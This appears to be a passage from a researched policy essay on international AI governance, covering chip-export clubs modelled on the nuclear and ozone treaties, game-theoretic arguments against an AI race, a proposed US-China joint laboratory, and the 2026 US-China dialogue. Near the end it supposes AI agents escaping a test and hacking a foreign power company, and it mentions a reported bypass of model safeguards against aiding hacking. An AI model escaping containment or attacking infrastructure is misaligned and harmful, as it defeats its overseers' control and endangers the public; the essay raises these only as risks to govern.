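The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, is the best-known case of states giving up one technology in return for help with another. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted it only to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that this would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots, and demanded something in return.

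The final text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised non-nuclear states the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The nuclear powers also agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. In exchange, the non-nuclear states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

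Stafford and Trager see these negotiations as an example of their Goldilocks effect. The superpowers made concessions because American intelligence had judged that several countries could build a bomb within a decade. Most other countries were far enough from building one to find help with civilian nuclear technology attractive.

The nuclear powers delivered only part of what they promised. They shared civilian technology, but all five still have nuclear weapons. They also shared the technology with some countries that had not joined the treaty. In 1974 India, which had not joined, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Most major suppliers then started to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. But in 2008 they exempted India from their export rules, even though it still had not joined the treaty.

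Nearly every country is a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, so the treaty's bargain failed with the states that wanted the bomb most. North Korea also kept its reactor and plutonium when it left.

Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons, out of about 40 that could build them. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the bargain, since some countries relied on American protection instead and some never wanted a bomb. Stafford and Trager cite one study which found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join the treaty. They also cite studies which found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, although one of these found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme.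 Civilian help without the treaty's obligations may well have encouraged states to pursue weapons.

AI chips resemble enriched uranium in that few countries can make them and the most dangerous systems require large quantities of them. O'Keefe considers the comparison imperfect, mainly because chips have far more harmless uses. Highly enriched uranium is rare in civilian life, so finding any is grounds for suspicion, but an inspector who finds 10,000 chips in a data centre still has to work out what they are being used for. Proposed devices built into the chips might reveal this, but nobody yet knows whether a determined government could defeat them.

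It is also harder with AI than with nuclear power to separate the technology an agreement offers from the technology it restricts. A country can run power reactors for decades without getting a bomb, but a general-purpose model that helps a hospital may be only slightly less advanced than the model the agreement is meant to control.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did better. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its 198 parties include every member of the United Nations, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty covers.

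Members had to stop buying these chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They later stopped selling the chemicals to non-members and importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could keep making CFCs but would lose most of its customers.

Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply. In 1990, members also agreed to set up a fund to cover these countries' additional costs. It began with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined, which they did in 1991 and 1992. Donors have since paid in more than $4 billion and agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

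In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explains why members kept to the treaty without a world government to enforce it. He argues mainly that the trade limits made each country's best choice depend on how many others had joined.

Suppose that complying with the safety rules costs a country 2 units, that it gains 1 unit from trade with each of ten other countries, and that members and non-members do not trade with each other. If four of the others have joined, the country nets 2 units by joining and 6 by staying out. If eight have joined, it nets 6 by joining and 2 by staying out. The country does better by joining once more than six others have joined, or more than five if a fund covers its compliance cost.

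This is an assurance game, so the treaty needed a way to get past the tipping point. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, together using two-thirds of the chemicals, had ratified it, so no country had to act first on its own.

Barrett also argues that the threat was credible because cutting off non-members was in members' own interest. If members had kept trading with outsiders, CFC factories could have moved abroad, and members would have lost the industry without saving the ozone layer. The fund mattered because a trade ban alone might have left poor countries worse off whether they joined or stayed out.

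### Would chips work like CFCs?

Chip controls have one advantage over the ozone treaty because advanced chips come from only a few suppliers. The club does not need to pass a tipping point in membership, and could work with a handful of members if they included all the main suppliers. Like the CFC limits, controls on chip exports also help to stop the dangerous activity from moving abroad.

But the Montreal Protocol addressed an easier problem. In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The same cuts would have brought about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country had made any, so the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. By contrast, a government that restrained its own AI developers while others raced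 might end up much worse off.

A country that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol and kept using CFCs gained only slightly cheaper refrigerators and had no prospect of dominating the members. With AI, a country might accept years without foreign chips if it hoped to build a system that gave it a decisive advantage.

The companies that made CFCs could replace their lost sales by selling substitutes. A chipmaker barred from exporting loses the customer, which gives it a strong reason to lobby against the ban. Illegal CFC production was also hard to hide for long. Air samples eventually exposed it in eastern China, but they can't detect a secret training run.

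### What the United States offers now

The United States has adopted some parts of Chips for Peace, but they do not form a coherent policy. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and controlled exports of some model weights. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued at the time for keeping some form of tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, and for using chips as leverage with states that had not chosen a side.

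On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protecting AI supply chains from theft and smuggling. The partners were the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, did not sign. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed working groups. The one on security and resilience is closest to O'Keefe's first commitment, while others would promote AI adoption and policies that favour innovation.

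On the same day, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a new export rule, which it said would stop restricted countries from accessing American chips through data centres elsewhere (BIS (2026)). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and two countries that had just signed the declaration, Singapore and the Emirates. Some American-owned or approved buyers are exempt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chip designers based in Israel, another signatory, face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

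These countries had signed the declaration but still faced the new restrictions, so access to AI hardly worked as a membership benefit. The required licences could still be granted, however, and the US government had reason to worry about smuggling.

The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Data centres already above that limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This closes a gap that would have undermined any club based on chips, since a country can use chips it does not own. The same rule formally removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which O'Keefe would keep for models known to be dangerous.

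Under a separate programme to promote exports, the US government on 16 November approved the first 33 groups of companies to sell complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. These groups get priority for export licences and help finding government finance. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had warned in June that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, the United States would be giving the reward without getting anything in return.

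In all these measures, the United States mainly asks other countries to protect its technology and keep it from China, but does not ask them to regulate their own frontier AI. It would be in a weak position to ask for this, because its own developers are bound mainly by the voluntary Accord. O'Keefe's first commitment would apply equally to the United States.

### Would members believe the offer?

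A club has to convince members that they will keep their access if they comply and lose it if they don't. Suppose a country gains 4 units of benefit a year from access and loses 1 by following the safety rules. If compliers kept their access in 90% of years and violators kept theirs in 70%, complying would gain the country only 0.8 units a year on average, less than the 1 it loses, so it would do better to ignore the rules. The incentive to comply depends on the gap between those two rates, which shrinks if the club is too forgiving or too erratic.

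Recent American policy has been erratic. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that stop the models from helping with hacking. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the department allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos again.

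The episode showed that a government can withdraw model access overnight. The reason in this case was a fault in an American product, so no foreign government could have kept its access by behaving better. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the legal basis for withdrawing access is unclear, because export law deals with things that cross borders and these models stayed in the United States. A country deciding whether to give up its own AI programme would notice that foreign users had little warning.

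Conversely, the club might be unwilling to punish an ally that breaks the rules. Cutting off a large customer would cost chipmakers money, and the country might host American troops or supply parts that the club needs.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests ways to make promises more credible, including a ratified treaty, joint oversight, valuable assets held in escrow, and small reversible steps. A country might at first halt its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. O'Keefe proposes that members agree on procedures to restrain the more powerful ones from acting alone. Requiring the United States to get other members' consent before cutting a country off would have made the June episode less likely, but it would also make a quick response to a real violation less likely.

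All this may not be enough near the end of the race. The essay concedes that a state with far more advanced AI than the rest might be able to break almost any promise with few consequences. Stafford and Trager's model has the same limit, because once the leader reaches transformative AI, it owes the laggard nothing. A government that foresaw this would want its share early and in a form it could keep, but those forms are also the most useful to a rival.

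### Leaks and rival suppliers

AI technology also spreads without anyone's permission. Smugglers move chips, developers publish model weights, and better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips. Each of these reduces what a state loses by staying out of the club. O'Keefe proposes extending the controls to cloud computing and dangerous weights, and making developers protect their models from theft. The club could tolerate some leaks as long as it kept outsiders from building frontier systems, which take far more chips than anyone can easily smuggle. But if a model two years behind the frontier is already dangerous, the controls would only delay its spread.

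The more serious objection is that a club led by Washington encourages its rivals to build their own chip supply. The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China is a partial test. From January 2026, the United States considered applications to sell them case by case, and it approved ten Chinese companies as buyers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which included independent testing of the chips, checks on buyers, and a cap at half the volume sold to American customers, but nothing about how safely the buyers developed AI.

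Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200 and related chips in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that China had by then restricted imports to depend less on American technology, and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Chinese companies wanted more computing power, but their government was willing to forgo it to develop its own industry.

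China's refusal suggests that the chance to buy chips is not enough to win over a major power, though it does not prove that a better offer would fail. The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, and American policy had changed so often that China had good reason to doubt the supply would last. Still, China would probably have sought its own supply whatever the United States offered. Smaller countries have fewer alternatives, though O'Keefe expects China to offer them technology with fewer conditions.

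China's foreign ministry criticised "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI after the San Francisco Declaration, VOA reports. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join his club, and he accepts that it would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and stayed out. But in Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is too far ahead has no reason to share anything. A stronger Chinese industry might therefore make the United States more willing to bargain, though it would also make China less willing to accept second place.

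## The United States and China: a proposed joint laboratory and an actual dialogue

The United States and China are the two countries most likely to build superintelligence, so an agreement that left out either would do little to slow the race. Many people in Washington would rather win the race than slow it. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America's biggest risk from AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

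### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing before they reject it. It rests on four claims.

1. Someone could build AGI soon. By AGI they mean AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.
2. Whoever controls AGI first will have enough power to dominate everyone else, because automated workers could rapidly improve its economy and its weapons. This is called a decisive strategic advantage.
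3. A rival with that power would be a grave threat to national security. American supporters of racing fear that China would use it to spread authoritarian rule.
4. The rival is already racing or soon will be.

If all four are true, a country that holds back alone may lose everything. It can't rely much on a rival's promise to hold back too if better algorithms and scattered data centres let the rival continue in secret. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

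Supporters of racing also argue that slowing AI development for the sake of safety would slow safety research too, because researchers need powerful models to study and may soon need them as assistants. They add that a delay would postpone cures and economic growth, and that a small lead could quickly become a very large one if AI starts to speed up AI research.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then change the payoffs to reflect one argument at a time. The table shows one country's payoff in each case.

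| After considering | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubts about the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They reduce the payoff for a joint race because AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, and making AI do what its designers intend would prevent only one of them. Like Katzke and Futerman, they warn that a race could also lead to war or a dangerous concentration of power. They add that AI might find a rival's missiles and submarines, and that a government afraid of losing its nuclear weapons might launch them in response to an ambiguous warning.

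Laws and treaties against these dangers take time, and racing leaves less of it. Racing also hurts technical safety research. If it doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one arrived. A test that found a dangerous ability would be of little use if nobody was willing to stop.

Racing alone is less rewarding because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A slightly better model might not be enough, and a large lead is hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level can stop the most determined theft by a state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. A country falling behind could steal the leader's model, copy it by training on its answers, or sabotage the leader's data centres.

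Even after these two changes, racing is at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, both choices pay 3, and if the rival races, racing pays 1 and holding back pays 0. The conclusion therefore depends on the last row, where the payoff for joint restraint rises from 3 to 5 because the two countries could work together on safety and would be less likely to go to war. That change makes the race an assurance game, which is how Katzke and Futerman also see it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as a ranking, but if they are taken literally, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same.

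Their table may understate their case. If the winner can't dominate the loser, holding back alone should also hurt a country less, but they leave that payoff at 0. If it rose above 1, a country would do better by holding back no matter what its rival did. Someone who still expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage would have no reason to change that payoff.

They also argued in 2025 that the two countries were not yet in a race, because governments had invested relatively little in frontier AI and many leading models were free to download. They warned that talk of a race could start one. This warning is harder to dismiss now that Bessent speaks openly of "the SI race" (SI is the Trump administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence").

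A country could also try to stop its rival by threatening it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter each other from building superintelligence by being ready to sabotage any project that gets close. This would require much less trust than a treaty. But if data centres became too secure for hackers, states could sabotage them only with missiles, and a mistaken strike could start a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't decide whether the threat would do more good than harm, but they are much more confident about cooperation.

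### When a moratorium would be in a state's interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for self-interested states to stop racing. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it isn't independent support for *Against racing to AGI*, because Dung helped write both. Two of the preprint's other authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

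In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. The payoffs are

- 1 for a state that wins safely,
- 1 − W for a state whose rival wins safely, and
- −C for both states if the winner loses control of its AI.

W ranges from 0 (it doesn't matter who wins) to 1 (the winner takes everything). A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 units of capability. The more capable state usually wins, and σ measures how uncertain the result is.

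Let s be the chance that a racing winner stays in control (0.85 here), let B be (1 − s)/σ, and let q be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. A state does better by pausing if

- C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1, when its rival pauses, and
- C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1, when its rival races.

For two evenly matched states, q is 0.5 and the formulas give these thresholds for C.

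| Assumptions | Pausing is better if the rival pauses | Pausing is better even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2, 15% risk | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 5% risk | 2.93 | 5.16 |

In the first row, losing safely is worth 0. If a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, C is 1 and both states race. If it is three times as bad, they are in an assurance game, and if it is ten times as bad, each will pause without any agreement. Pausing becomes easier if the winner gains less or the result is less certain.

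The 15% figure is debatable. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which many AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of some kind of disaster, though the typical estimate for human extinction was closer to 5%. A government that put the risk of racing at 5% would join a pause only if it considered a catastrophe almost three times as bad as a safe win is good. This comparison is rough because the model uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it, so a safer race is also a slower one.

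The result changes if one state has a lead. With the assumptions in the first row, a state that is 0.2 ahead can pause while its rival races and still have a 62% chance of winning. If C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the other state races. Above 3.56, both pause. A comfortable lead is a reason to slow down in this model, whereas American officials usually say that the United States must keep going because it is ahead. A lead of 0.1 would be too small, because a racing rival would overtake a leader that paused.

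The most important assumption in the formulas is that when both states pause, one of them still wins, with the same odds as before, no risk of catastrophe and no loss from delay. A lasting ban on superintelligence would have no winner. In the first row, a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each state. If each valued a lasting ban at only 0.25, the lower threshold would rise from 1.59 to about 3.6. States content with the world as it is might value a ban at more than 0.5, which would lower the threshold.

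Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see a loss of control as worse than they used to. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. The poll and the declaration show that people are worried, but not that any government fears a catastrophe more than it wants to win. In November 2026, Trump called AI "almost completely good". He also said he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). These remarks suggest that his C is probably fairly low.

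### A laboratory that both countries own

The moratorium model keeps the prize for getting the best AI first and examines when states would be too frightened to pursue it. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes removing that prize by giving both countries the best AI at the same time.

They argue that a country gives up much more by forgoing advanced AI than by scrapping nuclear missiles. It can spend the money saved on missiles on hospitals, but without advanced AI it also loses the new medicines and wealth that AI could bring. However, a model is software, so the leader can give its rival a copy at almost no cost. The rival then catches up immediately, and neither has an advantage.

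Goldstein and Salib want the United States and China to build their models together, in a laboratory better than any other in the world, because a promise to share every new model would not be believable. A country could hand over an inferior version and keep the best one for itself. In a joint laboratory, each country's researchers would help make the latest model, so neither government would need to trust the other to send it.

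The laboratory would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which would become "OpenSeek". It would offer the highest pay in the field to attract the best researchers. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it, which should give it the world's largest stock of computing power. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, to suit each country's politics and values.

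Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power used to run the models. Otherwise, one might be able to run 10,000 times as many copies as the other, and having the same model would not make them equals. Goldstein and Salib call this perhaps the most ambitious part of the plan. Current American policy works against such a split, since it limits the chips that China can buy or rent.

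### Secret projects and private rivals

Goldstein and Salib rely on the joint laboratory staying at the frontier, so that a country with a secret national project would have nothing better than what it already shared. They propose no inspections to find such projects.

This is hard to guarantee. Researchers would go home with all of the laboratory's knowledge, and a secret project could start from the joint model and need only a few private discoveries to get ahead. Those discoveries wouldn't matter much if domination requires a large lead, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect, but they might be decisive if AI can rapidly improve itself. The two governments would then need the same inspections as they would for a pause.

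The laboratory also has to be the best in the world, so it must stay ahead of private developers. Goldstein and Salib expect it to be more careful than national projects, because neither government would fear falling behind the other. But if Google and Anthropic kept racing, the laboratory would have to race them or lose the lead that the plan depends on. It could slow down safely only if both governments restrained their companies, and Goldstein and Salib don't explain how the governments would do this.

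### CERN and Intelsat

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954, is a common model for international AI projects. Its members share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A "CERN for AI" could give smaller countries access to research they could not fund on their own. But publishing everything would be reckless if the results included dangerous models, and it would be hard to prevent military use of a general-purpose system.

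Other proposals look to Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. Members' votes depended on how much they invested, and the United States began with a majority. Washington might find that arrangement easier to accept than an equal partnership with Beijing, but American control would also make China unlikely to join. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and later set up a rival system. A similar AI project could unite America's allies but leave the race between the United States and China unchanged. Goldstein and Salib's plan is harder to negotiate, but it includes China, the most important rival.

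### Theft, armies and concentrated power

A joint laboratory would put the best work of both countries in one place. Neither would need to steal from the other, but a third country or a criminal group could steal both countries' work at once. Goldstein and Salib propose no rules for protecting the laboratory's models. Strict security would conflict with their hope that researchers from both countries would exchange ideas freely.

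Equal access might not prevent war either. Goldstein and Salib argue that if both countries have powerful AI, the present balance of power will survive. Their argument holds if AI helps defenders as much as attackers. If AI allowed either country to destroy the other's nuclear forces in a surprise attack, both would have a reason to strike first, even with identical models. To avoid this, the laboratory would need to limit military use, but the limits would be difficult to enforce because each country would have its own version.

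The plan would also leave two governments with far more power than any other. Countries outside the arrangement would have no vote and no share of the computing power. Chinese and American citizens might worry too, since each government could use its version of the AI for surveillance at home. Goldstein and Salib write that the only downside of peace on AI is "giving up a shot at ruling the world", but for everyone outside the two governments, a jointly owned AI monopoly could be nearly as worrying as a single winner.

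### What the two governments agreed in September

The agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House on 24 September 2026 included nothing as ambitious as a joint laboratory. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs.

The American account comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. According to the fact sheet, both leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each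 side would have to tell the other.

The White House also set limits on where the talks could lead. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

In its account, China put more weight on joint action, saying that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, as Stan reports in *‘Always under human control’* (2026). According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

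### Bessent's account of the dialogue

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. They would also have a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

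He added that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development.

Exchanging testing practices could still affect the race. If American and Chinese experts used similar tests and both found that a new kind of model was hard to control, their governments might agree about the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that could move both states from racing to an assurance game. But sharing methods alone would not show either country how close its rival was.

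### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told the television network CNBC that they had reached an understanding on AI in warfare. He described it in several ways, which The Straits Times quoted in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*: people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved.

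The broadest of these statements would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the narrowest might cover only the decision to start an offensive. The word "involved" is also vague, because an officer who approved hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice would be involved in every decision without really making any of them.

VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included the understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The United States is also expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Frudd notes that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

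Trump said at a press conference that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but repeated that whoever won the AI race would win. In his speech at the summit, he had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his position with Xi's.

The Chinese account is more general. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites the state news agency Xinhua. That wording could include military decisions but doesn't specifically mention them. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that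 China also promised more cooperation on AI in its official summary, though neither side announced a major breakthrough.

If a Chinese or American commander broke the understanding as Bessent describes it, the other country's government would have no text to cite.

### What each side gains

Both countries would gain from a working incident channel, whether or not they kept racing. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing might think the US government had attacked it. If there was a 10% chance of this mistake, and the resulting clash would do each country 50 units of harm, a warning would spare each an expected 5 units. Washington should send the warning if admitting the accident would do the US 2 units of harm. If the warning also gave away a secret hacking technique, and losing it would do another 8 units of harm, Washington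 would probably keep quiet. A clear definition of an incident would help by settling in advance which accidents a country had to report.

The details were still unsettled on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, which said the governments should define them in the coming days.

The United States also gets safety talks without accepting any limit on its developers. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He argued that Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. On this view, the United States can cooperate on accidents and weapons while racing on everything else.

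China gets recognition as an equal partner in discussing AI risk and regular contact with a president who may be friendlier than some of his officials. Its more urgent aim is probably to prevent further chip controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". The talks had not stopped them by November. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips and remote computing three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent defended the restrictions the day after it.

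Neither government has publicly promised to limit the size of its training runs, delay a model or admit inspectors. Neither has said what it would do if the other ignored the understanding on military decisions. The dialogue therefore leaves the incentives to race almost unchanged, though regular contact between officials could make a later agreement easier to negotiate.

The obvious trade would be for the United States to give China access to American chips in return for limits on Chinese AI development, with matching limits on American developers. But the United States wants to protect its lead in chips, and China is trying to rely less on American ones. Trump and Xi were due to have another chance to discuss such a trade in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

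## International pledges to use AI for public benefit

Governments have made several pledges since 2025 to share the benefits of AI. In February 2026, the US and Chinese governments both endorsed a declaration that humanity should share these benefits, though Trump and Xi disagree about who should make the rules for AI. None of the pledges requires a country to slow its AI development, and most don't require anything an outsider could measure.

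### The summits in Paris and New Delhi

The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 drew participants from more than 100 countries. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed it, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) puts the number of countries at 61.

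The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement. The British government said it lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The statement set no amounts, deadlines or penalties, so the burden of keeping the promise can't have been much of an obstacle. Transformer's *Leaked*, which reproduced a draft the week before, reports that experts considered it a "wasted opportunity" with little concrete action.

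The summit's founding members also launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to connect public and private projects and reduce digital divides, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*. Current AI, the fund launched in Paris for this kind of work, started with commitments of about $400 million from governments, foundations and companies, or 16% of the $2.5 billion it hoped to raise over five years. These figures don't show how much the donors have paid, or whether they would have spent the money on similar projects anyway. Google was one of the first backers, but its support did not oblige it to slow the development of its own models.

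A year later, New Delhi hosted the first of these summits held in the Global South (broadly, developing countries) (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The published declaration has 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund (AI Impact Summit, 2026). The countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. Vikaspedia gives a later total of 91 endorsers.

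These governments could agree on the declaration because it requires so little of them. It does not commit anyone to pay, share or report anything, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The endorsers "take note of" a charter to widen access to basic AI resources, which they can do without accepting it, and of a collection of successful AI projects for other countries to copy.

The large sums announced in New Delhi were for infrastructure. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country had secured more than $250 billion in investment commitments, according to NewsX. India may benefit greatly, but a company that builds a data centre there to sell computing power is doing ordinary business and expects to make a profit. Its investment would have little to do with sharing AI, even if it spent every dollar it promised.

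### The United Nations and China

In 2024, UN members agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues suggested using the dialogue to negotiate how countries would share AI. One advantage of the UN is that it includes every country. Of seven recent international AI initiatives outside the UN, only the G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none. But Dennis and colleagues warn that the UN often moves too slowly to keep up with AI.

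The General Assembly set up the Dialogue in August 2025, together with a scientific panel, and planned a first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so it can't bind governments or collect money from them. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, has separately called for a $3 billion global fund to provide skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The $3 billion is a target that no government is required to help meet.

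China has gone further by setting up an organisation by treaty. When it proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, it called it a "useful supplement" to the UN and stressed respect for national sovereignty, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya, but not the United States, India or any EU country, according to Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. Eight more signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by November 38 had signed.

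The agreement still needed members' approval after it was signed. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that in November China became the first member to approve it. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. It is unclear whether the treaty is in force yet.

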